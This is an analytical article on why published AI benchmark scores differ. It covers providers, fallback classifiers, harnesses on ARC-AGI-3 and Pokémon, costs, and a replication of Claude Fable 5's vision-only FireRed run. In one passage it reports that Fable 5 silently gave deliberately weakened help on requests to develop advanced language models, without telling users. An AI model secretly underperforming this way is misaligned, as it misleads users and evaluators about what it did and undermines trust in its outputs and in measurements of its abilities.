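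Anyone can host an open model, so testers of these models also have to choose a provider. Epoch found that this choice affected scores more than any other part of how testers access a model. Scores varied most for GLM-4.6, a Chinese model. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes Epoch's chart, in which the model's scores on the same GPQA Diamond questions range from around 80% with the best providers to below 40% with the worst.

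Most of the problems Epoch AI found were failures of service. Some providers limited the rate of requests, returned empty or cut-off replies, or capped answers at a shorter length than they advertised. Others were too slow for the ten-minute limit. Epoch retried each failed request up to three times and then counted it as wrong, so the lowest scores probably reflect the providers more than the model's reasoning. Epoch normally clears such errors before publishing a score on its own site. These problems affected new models more than established ones, which is unfortunate because most people want to test a model in its first week.

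Testers of closed models such as Astra have fewer providers to choose from, but their results can still depend on which API they use. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on a coding benchmark when testers use its newer API instead of the older standard one. The developer MiniMax reports a difference of 23 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark between its own API implementation and the standard one. Some benchmarks also use a second model to grade answers or play the part of a customer, and Epoch found that the choice of this model can noticeably change the score.

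Token limits have a similar effect. Epoch AI limits how many tokens a model can use on each FrontierMath problem, and the model has to submit an answer once it has used a certain number. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised the limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it, then re-ran only some recent, high-performing models. Scores from before and after the change were therefore measured under different conditions, even though the problems are the same.

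Launch tables rarely include these details. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, compared the tables from a week in September 2026 when Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all released models. Claude Opus 5 scores 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, in Anthropic's and Google's tables, but 68.3% in Meta's. Google copied its figure from Anthropic, so the two matching scores come from one measurement. On another test, AutomationBench, Opus 5 scores 26.9% in Anthropic's table and 50.3% in Meta's. Marie thinks differences this large are unlikely to reflect the model's ability alone, and suspects that the benchmark version, harness, tools, budget or scoring differed. He doesn't mind developers quoting each other's scores, but objects that a developer can tune the setup for its own new model while using older or lower-effort results for its rivals.

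When testers do match the setup, they can get similar scores even for agents. Anthropic ran OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent completes by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic used the same harness and effort level as Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports a score of 83%, compared with Harbor's 81%.

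The same document describes a failed replication in which, unusually, the developer got lower scores than the outside tester. Surge AI, an outside company, tested Claude Fable 5 on its own benchmark of questions about long documents, and Anthropic couldn't reproduce Surge's figures in its own harness. One known difference is that Anthropic shortened documents that were too large to send, whereas Surge dropped them and averaged only over completed runs. Few people would suspect Anthropic of deflating its own model's results, so this case shows that a gap between two testers is not in itself a sign of dishonesty.

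### When another model answers

Even if a tester matches every setting, a different model can answer some of the requests sent to Fable 5. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it said that separate AI systems called classifiers screen requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answers the flagged requests, which Anthropic calls a fallback. Anthropic also sells Fable 5's underlying model to selected organisations as Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards removed.

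Anthropic said that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involve no fallback and that in those sessions the model performs effectively as well as Mythos 5. Fallback can be much more common on benchmarks. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tested Fable 5 before its launch, recorded it in about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, and Anthropic reported it in 20.9% of Terminal-Bench trials. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% on Terminal-Bench, Fable 5 84.3%, and Opus 4.8 on its own 82.7%, so the safeguards removed most of the new model's lead. For several other benchmarks, Anthropic's summary table has a score for Mythos 5 but none for Fable 5, so the public can't try to reproduce the published number.

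Testers can include the weaker model's answers to flagged tasks, which fairly reflects what a user with fallback receives. They can also count flagged tasks as failures, or leave them out and score only what Fable 5 did alone. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, shows how much this choice can matter, even on GPQA Diamond, where Epoch had found outside scores so close to developers' own. The testing company Vals AI gave Fable 5 93.18% on that benchmark with fallback and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. Opus 4.8 had therefore supplied the right answer to about 38% of the questions.

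Later figures from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) confirm that the effect depends heavily on the subject. Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 both served as fallbacks for this successor model.

| Model and test | Fallback answers included | Fallback tasks counted as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Vals Index (overall score) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.02% | 79.03% |
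| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 22.90% | 10.69% |

Leaving the flagged tasks out creates a different problem, since the remaining tasks aren't a random sample. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 did alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Some of that difference may come from the tasks, because the classifiers mainly flagged science. The article argues that the safeguards have made it impossible to measure Fable 5's abilities directly. That seems right for the flagged subjects, but a tester who publishes scores under two rules, as Vals does, at least lets readers pick the score that matches their own use.

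To do this, a tester must know which model answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, recorded the switch in a separate log and not in the answer, so evaluators had to search for it. According to the original system card, quoted in Willison (2026), Fable 5 would not switch models when asked to help develop advanced language models. It would instead give less effective help without telling the user, so evaluators had no switch to find. After complaints from researchers, an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company would make this safeguard visible, with flagged requests going to Opus 4.8. In the days before the change, a tester in that field could have had the right model name and settings and still received deliberately weakened answers.

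Requests for games and 3D scenes are unlikely to trigger these safeguards often, but they still can. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover files and search results as well as the user's message. The rules also change. Anthropic suspended and later restored access to Fable 5, updated the biology classifier in August, and now sends flagged biology requests to Opus 5. A tester who repeats a June run in the autumn may get a different mixture of models under the same name. API users get a refusal unless they have set up fallback themselves, so two testers can get different results from the same prompt on the same day.

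### What a replication costs

The December o3 preview's 1,024-sample run on 100 puzzles would have cost $456,000 at the prices ARC Prize later used as an estimate. Few outside testers could pay that, and the released o3 didn't offer as much computation at any price. Most tests are much cheaper, but the costs add up. Artificial Analysis spent about $2,200 to run Fable 5 once through Humanity's Last Exam, a large set of expert questions, and had never paid more for that test. An ARC-AGI-3 run of Astra cost roughly ten times as much.

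Testers often save money by repeating the test fewer times. Epoch AI used four runs per model in its comparison of providers, when 8 to 32 would be usual. The random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so it is twice as large with four runs as with sixteen. More runs don't reduce the variation that comes from having few questions. At a score of 85% on 198 questions, that part of the standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 points, however often the tester repeats the test.

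Testers also take shortcuts when they are short of time. When Epoch AI tested Grok 4 on the hardest FrontierMath problems in July 2025, network errors and timeouts affected 8 of the 48. Epoch scored those without retrying them, which usually meant they counted as wrong. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it used an outside provider to keep the problems secure, ran into a high error rate, and scored a random sample of 100 problems instead of the full set.

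Because of the expense, testers often rely on funding or credits from the companies they test, and many of these tests would probably not happen without that support. OpenAI gave ARC Prize credits for its additional testing of o3. xAI paid Epoch AI for the Grok 4 evaluation, though Epoch signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full control over what it published. Readers have reason to worry about such arrangements, but the results don't look biased in the companies' favour. Epoch published a score of 2% for Grok 4 on those hardest problems, and 10% for o3 after OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

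A tester who can afford to use a system may still reject its terms. Anthropic requires all users of Fable 5 to let it keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms because it would have had to hand over its private questions.

Testers who need to save time or money may well avoid high effort, since it is the slowest and most expensive setting. Their scores will then often be lower than the developers' own, even when everyone is honest and competent. Developers could reduce the problem by publishing results at several effort levels with the cost of each, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* does. A tester who can only afford medium effort could then compare scores at that level.

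## What the software around a model adds to its score

The harness, the software that connects a model to a task, can affect the score more than the effort level does. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize measured 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The benchmark consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the controls, the goal and how to reach it, and then use that knowledge in several harder levels.

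A harness affects the score through what it shows the model, which tools it provides, what it remembers and when it ends a run.

### What each part makes up for

Many models read pictures poorly, so a harness can describe the scene in symbols instead. An ARC-AGI-3 board is a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, and ARC Prize's harness sends it as text. A harness from NVIDIA does the same, while another, VISTA, mainly uses a picture of the board. A model that receives text doesn't have to judge from pixels whether a cell is a wall, so its high score is weak evidence that it could play from screenshots.

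The harness also has to turn the model's reply into a move. According to the documentation for ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Benchmarking Harness*, this harness tries again when a structured reply is invalid, so a formatting error doesn't count as a bad move.

Tools make up for a model's unreliable calculation. A model that plans a long route by reasoning alone can easily lose track of a wall, but if it can run code, it can write a program that searches the possible routes. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness of that name in which GPT-5.5 wrote such a program for a game with two blocks that move together. The program found routes of more than 50 actions.

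A model starts each request with only what the harness sends it, so it needs some form of memory to learn from earlier moves. The harness can store everything, or let the model write notes and keep only those. Notes are shorter but can preserve mistakes. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes a remedy in which each memory entry carries a confidence level from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule the agent has repeatedly confirmed).

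Models also get stuck and repeat plans that have already failed. NVIDIA's harness includes a supervisor that checks for this and can redirect the main agent. Other harnesses end the run after a set number of actions, which is cheaper but can lower the score.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring affects how much a stopping rule lowers a model's result. According to ARC Prize's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a level's score is the human baseline number of actions divided by the model's number, squared, with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

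To save money, ARC Prize stops a model that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The report calls the effect on scores negligible, because a model that slow could score only about 4% on the level anyway. That seems right for the level itself, but the levels come in order, so a model stopped on level two also gets nothing for later levels that it might have played well. Fox and colleagues' results show that limits can affect scores. Claude Fable 5 scored 82.1% on the public games with a limit of 500 actions per game, counting the better of two runs, and 94.6% in a single run with a limit of 2,000.

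### Why Astra's two scores differ

On each turn, the standard harness sends the model the board, and the model generates private reasoning followed by a visible reply that ends with an action. The harness plays the action and keeps the reply but discards the reasoning. The model's input on the next turn therefore includes its earlier moves and the notes it wrote, but not the reasoning that led to them. If the model worked out what a switch does but wrote only "move left", it has to work that out again.

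The harness also removes old messages once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). A board takes up 4,096 characters, so at one board per action the model can see only about the last 42 boards. Even in the quickest of the games that PRO-LONG consistently finished with GPT-5.5, a successful run typically took 157 actions. A rule that the model discovered on level one can therefore disappear from the conversation by level three, unless the model wrote it down and kept repeating it.

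The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning and uses compaction instead of deleting old messages. OpenAI had tried the same two settings on Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026. Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI reports that Sol also needed less reasoning per move once it could build on its earlier conclusions about the game. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, so how much each contributed to the gain is unknown.

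ARC Prize tested Astra at six effort levels on its semi-private games, which it doesn't publish but does send to developers' servers during tests.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
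| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

In the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the standard harness. Effort changed the score by up to 45 points in the standard harness but only about 3 in the adapter, where all the scores are close to the ceiling. More effort also usually made a run cheaper, probably because a model that thinks more per move needs fewer moves, though ARC Prize doesn't break the costs down.

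Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. ARC Prize offers no explanation, but the system prompt in its March report may help explain it. The prompt says that the model's entire reply will carry over to the next turn. With no private reasoning, the model may do its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it may think briefly in private and lose that reasoning by the next turn. This would also explain why low effort does better than no effort in the adapter, which preserves both the private reasoning and the reply.

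Chance could account for some of it, because ARC Prize's testing policy is to use a single run for each score. It probably doesn't account for all of it. With 55 semi-private games, and assuming that scores vary between games as much as they possibly could, the gap of 17.7 points is still slightly more than two standard errors. (The same policy limits runs to $10,000 each, which every Astra run in the table exceeded.)

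### Astra and human players

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public before launching the benchmark. For each level, it calculated the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer per level at maximum effort in the adapter.

This comparison is demanding for the model because the median excludes people who gave up on a level. OpenAI estimates from the gameplay logs that the average human tester would have scored only 48% on the public games. ARC Prize is right that people can solve the games, but it included a game if at least two of the ten people who tried it finished it.

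A run that takes fewer actions can still cost more. ARC Prize paid its testers about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game they completed. Astra's cheapest run cost about $315 per game, assuming 55 games. The human figures come from people who remembered their own thinking between moves, so the adapter is arguably closer to their playing conditions than the standard harness is.

### What code tools add

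ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, which lets the model write and run programs. ARC Prize describes what Astra built but doesn't report a score. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a navigation program, then separate programs for combat and for moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened on the board. ARC Prize treats these runs as the joint performance of the model and its tools, since the human testers didn't have a code interpreter or a scratch pad.

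PRO-LONG records every action and every board in a single file, which the agent can search with code. GPT-5.5, an earlier model, had scored 0.4% in ARC Prize's own test. On the public games, it scored 24.0% as an ordinary coding agent with a limit of 500 actions per game, and 41.2% when Fox and colleagues added the PRO-LONG file. Both public-game scores are averages over five runs.

Fox and colleagues then took tools away to see which ones mattered.

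| What GPT-5.5 could use | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Full record, reading only | 23.1% |
| Full record, reading and text search | 27.2% |
| Full record, reading, text search and Python | 38.3% |
| Full record and all the usual coding tools | 41.2% |
| All the usual coding tools, no record | 24.0% |

A complete record was of little use to a model that could only read it, and a model with code tools but no record scored about the same. Having both raised the score about 17 points above either alone. Assigning separate point values to memory and tools would therefore be misleading, because the benefit of each depends on the other. The benefit probably depends on the model too, since one that programs less well would gain less from Python.

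Memory outside the model also reduced the harm from a small context window. When Fox and colleagues made compaction start at 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, PRO-LONG did no worse, while the agent without the record declined steadily. When they deleted each agent's own files after every call, the score of the agent without the record fell by about four points and PRO-LONG's barely changed.

These gains are large compared with the margins of error (3.5 points for PRO-LONG's 41.2%), but they come from games that anyone can download. Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two of their models were released after the benchmark, so those models may have been trained on the games. That could raise scores both with and without the record, so it is a bigger problem for the absolute scores than for the difference between them.

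### Nvidia's 100% and OpenAI's revised figures

*OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, reports that Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but completed every level in Nvidia's harness. Both results are genuine, but they come from different tests. Nvidia's agent completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and got the full score of 100. The 30.2% is ARC Prize's official result at high effort, the only effort level that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports for ARC-AGI-3. Nvidia ran the model at a different effort setting.

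TNW isn't much to blame for the comparison, because Nvidia makes it in its own subheading. Further down, Nvidia warns that the two numbers do not directly measure what its harness contributed. It also says that its experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the memory system, the part of the harness it thinks may matter over long games.

Perfect scores on the public games are also less impressive than they sound. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% by replaying human moves. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026) reports a perfect score for an agent using GPT-5.6, and 96.42% for the smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash after it learned from manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. The second result is useful evidence that one model can teach another, but a model with a manual is no longer exploring an unfamiliar game. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, reports 99.95% with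 Opus 5 and has published its code, so outsiders can at least check that result.

It isn't clear which set of games is harder. ARC Prize's March report calls the public games materially easier than the private ones, but its current testing policy calls the public games harder than the semi-private ones. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the March report better.

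TNW's headline is too strong, since the same two settings didn't bring Sol close to 99.9%. Astra also beat Sol by 55 points in the standard harness, which TNW itself calls an enormous jump. But TNW fairly criticizes the comparison that spread after launch, between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because those scores come from different harnesses. OpenAI printed them side by side in its launch table, with a footnote about Astra's settings, even though it had argued five weeks earlier that the standard harness had held Sol back.

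TNW also reports that OpenAI revised several figures after publication. Forlini (2026) first reported the revisions in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, after comparing archived copies of the launch page. Some of the changes made Astra look better, but OpenAI has since reversed the most striking ones.

| Figure | First version | Revised to | Launch page since then |
|---|---|---|---|
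| Astra, hallucination rate | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| Sol, recent software exploits | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Fable 5.1, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| Sol, FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |

TNW's statement that Fable's score "settled at 83%" is therefore out of date. OpenAI told Forlini that results vary by a few points with the exact version of the model, the harness and the run. It also said that Sol's 11.5% came from an effort level that customers can't buy. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suggested that developers may re-run tests under different conditions to get better numbers. The return to the original figures looks more like confusion than a plan to inflate Astra's scores, but readers can't be sure because OpenAI published no list of changes.

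Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score also changed, from 98.6% in a draft for journalists to 99.9%. ARC Prize's table lists both scores, the first at maximum effort and the second at high effort. OpenAI probably just switched to the higher of these two existing results, which fits its stated practice of reporting the highest score at any effort level.

### Claude and Gemini on Pokémon

An earlier dispute over harnesses involved two public video streams in 2025. David Hershey of Anthropic had Claude play *Pokémon Red*. Joel Z, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, then built a similar stream on which Gemini 2.5 Pro played *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game. By the time Google staff were promoting Gemini's progress, Gemini had got almost twice as far as Claude and had taken about 68,000 actions, compared with about 215,000 for Claude.

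| | Claude's harness | Gemini's harness |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | Screenshot with a coordinate grid | Screenshot with more detailed text labels |
| Game information as text | Some facts from the game's memory | A text version of a small map, among other things |
| Navigation | Tool that walks to a chosen square on the screen | Mostly individual moves, later a route planner for explored areas |
| Changes during the run | Few | Frequent |

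The two models had trouble reading the game's pictures, so Gemini's labels and text map helped considerably. They let Gemini read where the walls were instead of having to recognise them. Claude's walking tool was useful too, but it could only reach squares already on the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around large obstacles.

Joel Z gave Gemini a route planner on 14 April, and Gemini used it to get through a maze in the Rocket Hideout. The planner was a second copy of Gemini, instructed to follow a standard search method step by step. It could plot a course halfway across a map if Gemini had already explored the area. Gemini still worked out the routes itself, but Joel Z had supplied the method and decided when Gemini needed it.

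The action counts are almost meaningless as a comparison because the two harnesses gave the models different information and different ways to move. Gemini's total also combines moves from before and after Joel Z improved its harness, and leaves out roughly the first 48 hours, which the counter missed. Claude made its last significant advance at about 118,000 actions and was stuck for the remaining 45% of its total. Comparing the streams a few weeks earlier would have given a very different ratio.

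There was also only one Gemini run, and luck matters in Pokémon. Gemini failed a difficult section called the Safari Zone on one attempt because its bag was full and it couldn't accept an item it needed. Joel Z said his stream didn't show that Gemini was better than Claude at the game. It did show that Gemini could get through much of a long game with that much help, which few people had expected from a general-purpose model.

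Hershey's simpler harness was more useful for finding a model's faults than one that helps the model finish the game. When Claude Opus 4.5 played in late 2025, it spent about four days circling a gym while the tree it needed to cut down was visible on the screen. A text label on the tree would have saved those days, but it would also have hidden the fault.

### Separating the model from the harness

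A tester who wants to know how much the model and the software around it, called the harness, each contribute has to change one while keeping the other the same. *The PokéAgent Challenge* (2026), which grew out of a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, was an attempt to make this possible for Pokémon. One of its two tracks is a speedrun of *Pokémon Emerald* with a standard way of measuring progress. It comes with a modular, open-source agent system, so researchers can test different models in the same harness, or replace one module and keep the model.

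With two models and two harnesses, for instance, a tester needs four scores, one for each pairing. If both models gain about the same from the better harness, the tester can reasonably give a single figure for the harness's contribution. If one gains much more, as the PRO-LONG results suggest can happen with combinations of tools, the contribution depends on the model. The two Pokémon streams provided only two of the four scores, and they differed in both model and harness.

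Similar experiments on ARC-AGI-3 keep the model fixed. Karten compared his own harness with one called Hermes, using the same Gemini model and matched interfaces, and played each of the 25 public games once. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compares four variants of a single Codex agent, all with the same files and tools and a simple controller that contains no strategy for the games. The variants differ in only two respects, so any difference in their scores has few possible causes.

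A shared harness can still suit one model better than another, for example because its author wrote the instructions while testing with that model. Developers also increasingly train their models to work with particular tools and forms of memory. Removing those tools and memory isolates the model in a sense, but may leave a system that nobody would use.

### A neutral harness or the developer's own

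ARC Prize built its standard harness to test every model under the same minimal conditions. In its March report, it argues that future general intelligence shouldn't need a custom-built system for each new task, and that a benchmark shouldn't reward the human ingenuity that goes into building such a system. As evidence, it describes harnesses that researchers had built around three of the public games. With one of these harnesses, from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, but stayed at 0% on another game, BP35.

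ARC Prize concludes that such gains don't carry over to unfamiliar games. The example only partly supports this, because the researchers' harness failed on one new game but helped on TR87, which also wasn't one of the three games they had worked from. The concern is still reasonable, since a designer who knows the games can put part of the solution into the harness. A high score then doesn't show that the model worked it out.

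OpenAI justifies using its own settings by saying that it trains its models to keep their private reasoning and deploys them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. It also cites Sol's success in other games, including a completed run of *Pokémon FireRed*, as a reason to doubt the 7.8%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra confirmed that these settings can make a very large difference.

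These results also weaken the claim that testing models under identical conditions is fair. With the standard harness, Astra scored much lower at low effort than at no effort. If a harness can reverse the order of two settings of one model, it could also reverse the order of two models by penalising the one that does more hidden reasoning. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested Sol through an older interface, which lacked features that Claude's interface already had.

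A neutral harness can also make it harder to tell why a model failed. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with a correct strategy for each game. This can identify where a model went wrong, but not whether it would have made the same mistake if the harness had kept its earlier reasoning.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts much of OpenAI's argument. In a reply reported by The Decoder, he rules out harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He allows general settings if their makers didn't develop them for ARC-AGI-3 and every API customer can use them. He concedes that different settings for different developers could create a parity problem, but thinks this is acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

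Chollet's rule would exclude a manual for the games and allow OpenAI's two settings. The rule will become harder to apply, because a developer could notice that a feature helps on a benchmark and then add it to its API for everyone. ARC Prize expects developers to build useful ideas from outside harnesses into their own products. That would be good for customers but make it difficult to tell whether a feature is general or was built for the test.

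The argument that native settings show what customers can get also holds only for some customers. Anyone can turn on OpenAI's settings, but a company that uses Astra through another firm's software may not have them, so its results could be closer to those in the standard harness. Outsiders also can't read the private reasoning that the adapter preserves, which makes it harder for them to find out how the model solved a game.

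ARC Prize now plans to report both results and label the harness each time, which is better than choosing one. But its summary list, *Results*, has a single column of ARC-AGI-3 scores. The column gives 7.78% for Sol's model family and 30.16% for Opus 5, both from the standard harness, and 99.95% for Astra's family, which must be from the adapter. In November 2026 it listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming a harness. Readers can't tell from the column how much of the rise since July is due to better models.

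The best harness depends on what the tester wants to know. Someone deciding whether to buy access to a model should test it in the harness they intend to use. A tester ranking models would ideally run each one in both kinds of harness and be wary of any ranking that changes between them. A tester repeating a developer's demonstration should begin with the developer's own harness. If OpenAI built a Blender scene with Astra in Codex, a failure in another program doesn't count as a failed replication, because the agent may have had different tools and may not have kept a record of its earlier steps.

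## Prior knowledge and the Pokémon FireRed run

*Prior knowledge* is what a model already knows about a task from its training data, and it can be extensive for an old and popular game. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPT-5 already knew the way into Saffron City in *Pokémon Red*. The player has to buy water from a vending machine on the roof of a department store in another city and give it to the thirsty guards at the gate. A newcomer would have to discover this by exploring.

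Prior knowledge is different from a leaked answer, which is the solution to the test itself, such as a recorded list of button presses that completes a game. A model with that list would need no skill, but a model that has only absorbed a guide still has to find its way through the forest and win the fights.

Prior knowledge is also different from help that the harness gives during the run, such as the data from the game's memory that Gemini received in *Pokémon Blue*, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). A tester can remove that help by changing the software, but prior knowledge is in the model itself, so a model given no maps, hints or coordinates may still know the map.

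### Anthropic's claim

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model "beat FireRed with a minimal, vision-only harness". *Pokémon FireRed* is a remake of *Pokémon Red*, set in the same region, Kanto. *Vision-only* means the model gets information about the state of the game from screenshots alone. Anthropic illustrated the claim with a 52-second time-lapse of the whole game and stated in the caption that the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game's state.

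The blogger Qingze Hu tried to repeat the result in July 2026 and described the attempt in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*. By then Anthropic had not published its code, defined "minimal", or disclosed the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts, so Hu had to guess at the harness from the caption, Anthropic's writing about harnesses, and a starter kit from David Hershey, who ran the earlier *Pokémon Red* stream.

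Hu had already examined nine open-source harnesses for playing Pokémon with language models, and concluded that "vision-only" is mostly a marketing term among them. Some developers say the model sees only the screen, but their harnesses also read the player character's coordinates from the game's memory and add them to every prompt. In one harness, the screenshot never reaches the model. Only one of the nine gives the model screenshots alone, and its runs stop at 100 turns because it has no way to store memories. Anthropic's caption is more specific than the usual "vision-only" label, but outsiders still can't inspect the software.

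### The replication

Hu's harness is about 800 lines of Python. On each turn, Fable 5 receives one new screenshot and its own notes, which it can rewrite, and replies with a short sequence of button presses. Every 20 turns, the harness has the model compact the conversation into a summary. The model gets no map, no grid over the screenshot and no data from the game's memory. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of *FireRed*, which probably made the text harder to read.

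Fable 5 won the first of the game's eight gym badges after 1,785 turns and $65.40. Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, which took 6 hours 45 minutes and cost $73.50. By then the model had three Pokémon and had reached Route 3, on the way to the next city. It also learned some of the terrain by trial and error. Early on, it bumped into a ledge, found a gap further along, and noted that a player can only cross ledges downwards.

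The harness gives the model a little help, but no knowledge about Pokémon. It waits for the screen to settle before taking each picture, and the prompt includes instructions for skipping the opening film and handling repeated failures. Hu writes that the game ran in real time and never paused while the model was thinking. This is hard to reconcile with the prompt, which states that the game advances only when the model acts, or with the in-game clock, which moved about 19 minutes in a session of nearly seven hours. The discrepancy makes little difference here, because Pokémon mostly waits for the player's input.

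Hu considers finishing the game a matter of budget, and estimates that it would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars. The figures behind the estimate give a much wider range. A human playthrough takes about 25 hours, so scaling up from the run's 19 minutes on the clock gives roughly 158,000 turns and $5,800. In a later post, Hu puts the run at about 10% of the main story, which would imply 20,000 turns and $735. Both calculations assume the model never gets stuck for good, and winning one badge out of eight is not enough to show that.

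### Oak's Parcel

Hu was ready to report a plain success before reading the notes and reasoning from the whole run. At turn 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, the model had written a plan to beat its rival, go north to Viridian City, get "Oak's Parcel" at the shop and take it back to Professor Oak. The model didn't receive the parcel until turn 219. The game was in Chinese and hadn't yet mentioned the parcel when the model wrote its English name, so the name must have come from its training.

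Under the heading "CRITICAL RULE", the prompt instructed the model not to rely on memorized knowledge of Pokémon games and to trust only the screenshot and its notes. In a sense the model followed this rule, since it waited for the screen to confirm what it expected. Hu argues that no wording could work better, because even recognising a health bar depends on prior knowledge. That seems right, so testers can't remove a model's knowledge of a game by telling the model to ignore it.

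Some of Hu's other evidence is weaker. In its reasoning, the model at one point recognises an opponent as the boy on Route 3 with a famous line about shorts, and tries to recall his team. But the API returned only summaries of the model's thinking, and even the full text might not reflect how the model chose which buttons to press. The note about the parcel avoids this problem because its prediction was correct, however the model arrived at it. The model also used English place names throughout, which shows that it could match them to the Chinese ones but not that it knew the map.

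Some of Hu's turn numbers are inconsistent. The milestone table puts the model's win in its first battle against the rival at turn 72, but the note predicting that battle is from turn 78. The post also places a battle on Route 3 at turn 1,725, although the model reached that road after winning the badge at turn 1,785. Errors of a few dozen turns wouldn't change the finding about the parcel, and Hu has published the full log and every frame, so anyone can check.

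It is harder to tell how much the knowledge helped. In *Further Optimizing the Vision-Only Harness*, Hu describes two runs of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on the same translation. Its notes also named later stops in advance, including Pewter City and its gym leader, Brock, but it kept going back and forth around Route 1. In one run it dropped the note saying it had delivered the parcel, and spent about 470 turns on an errand it had already finished. Similarly, in *FlashAdventure* (2025), a benchmark of adventure games, GPT-4o showed knowledge of one game's content but failed to carry out the matching action. It did worse overall than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which showed no sign of knowing the games tested. Knowing the route isn't enough to complete a game, though it may save a capable player a lot of time.

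### The comparison with Pokémon Crystal

Hu ran the same model and harness on *Pokémon Crystal*, again in Chinese, to find out whether memory explained the *FireRed* result. *Crystal* begins in a different region, Johto. In 763 turns, including restarts from the beginning, Fable 5 failed three times to cross Route 29, one of the first roads in the game. It identified the ledges as one-way and recorded which gaps it had tried, but it still hadn't got through when the API credit ran out and the session ended.

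Hu concludes that the model's fluency depends on how detailed its memory is rather than on how well it sees. On this account, the model remembered *FireRed* step by step but had only a rough memory of what to do in *Crystal*. The comparison is too weak to support this, because there was only one session for each game and the maps were different. Route 29 may be harder to cross by sight.

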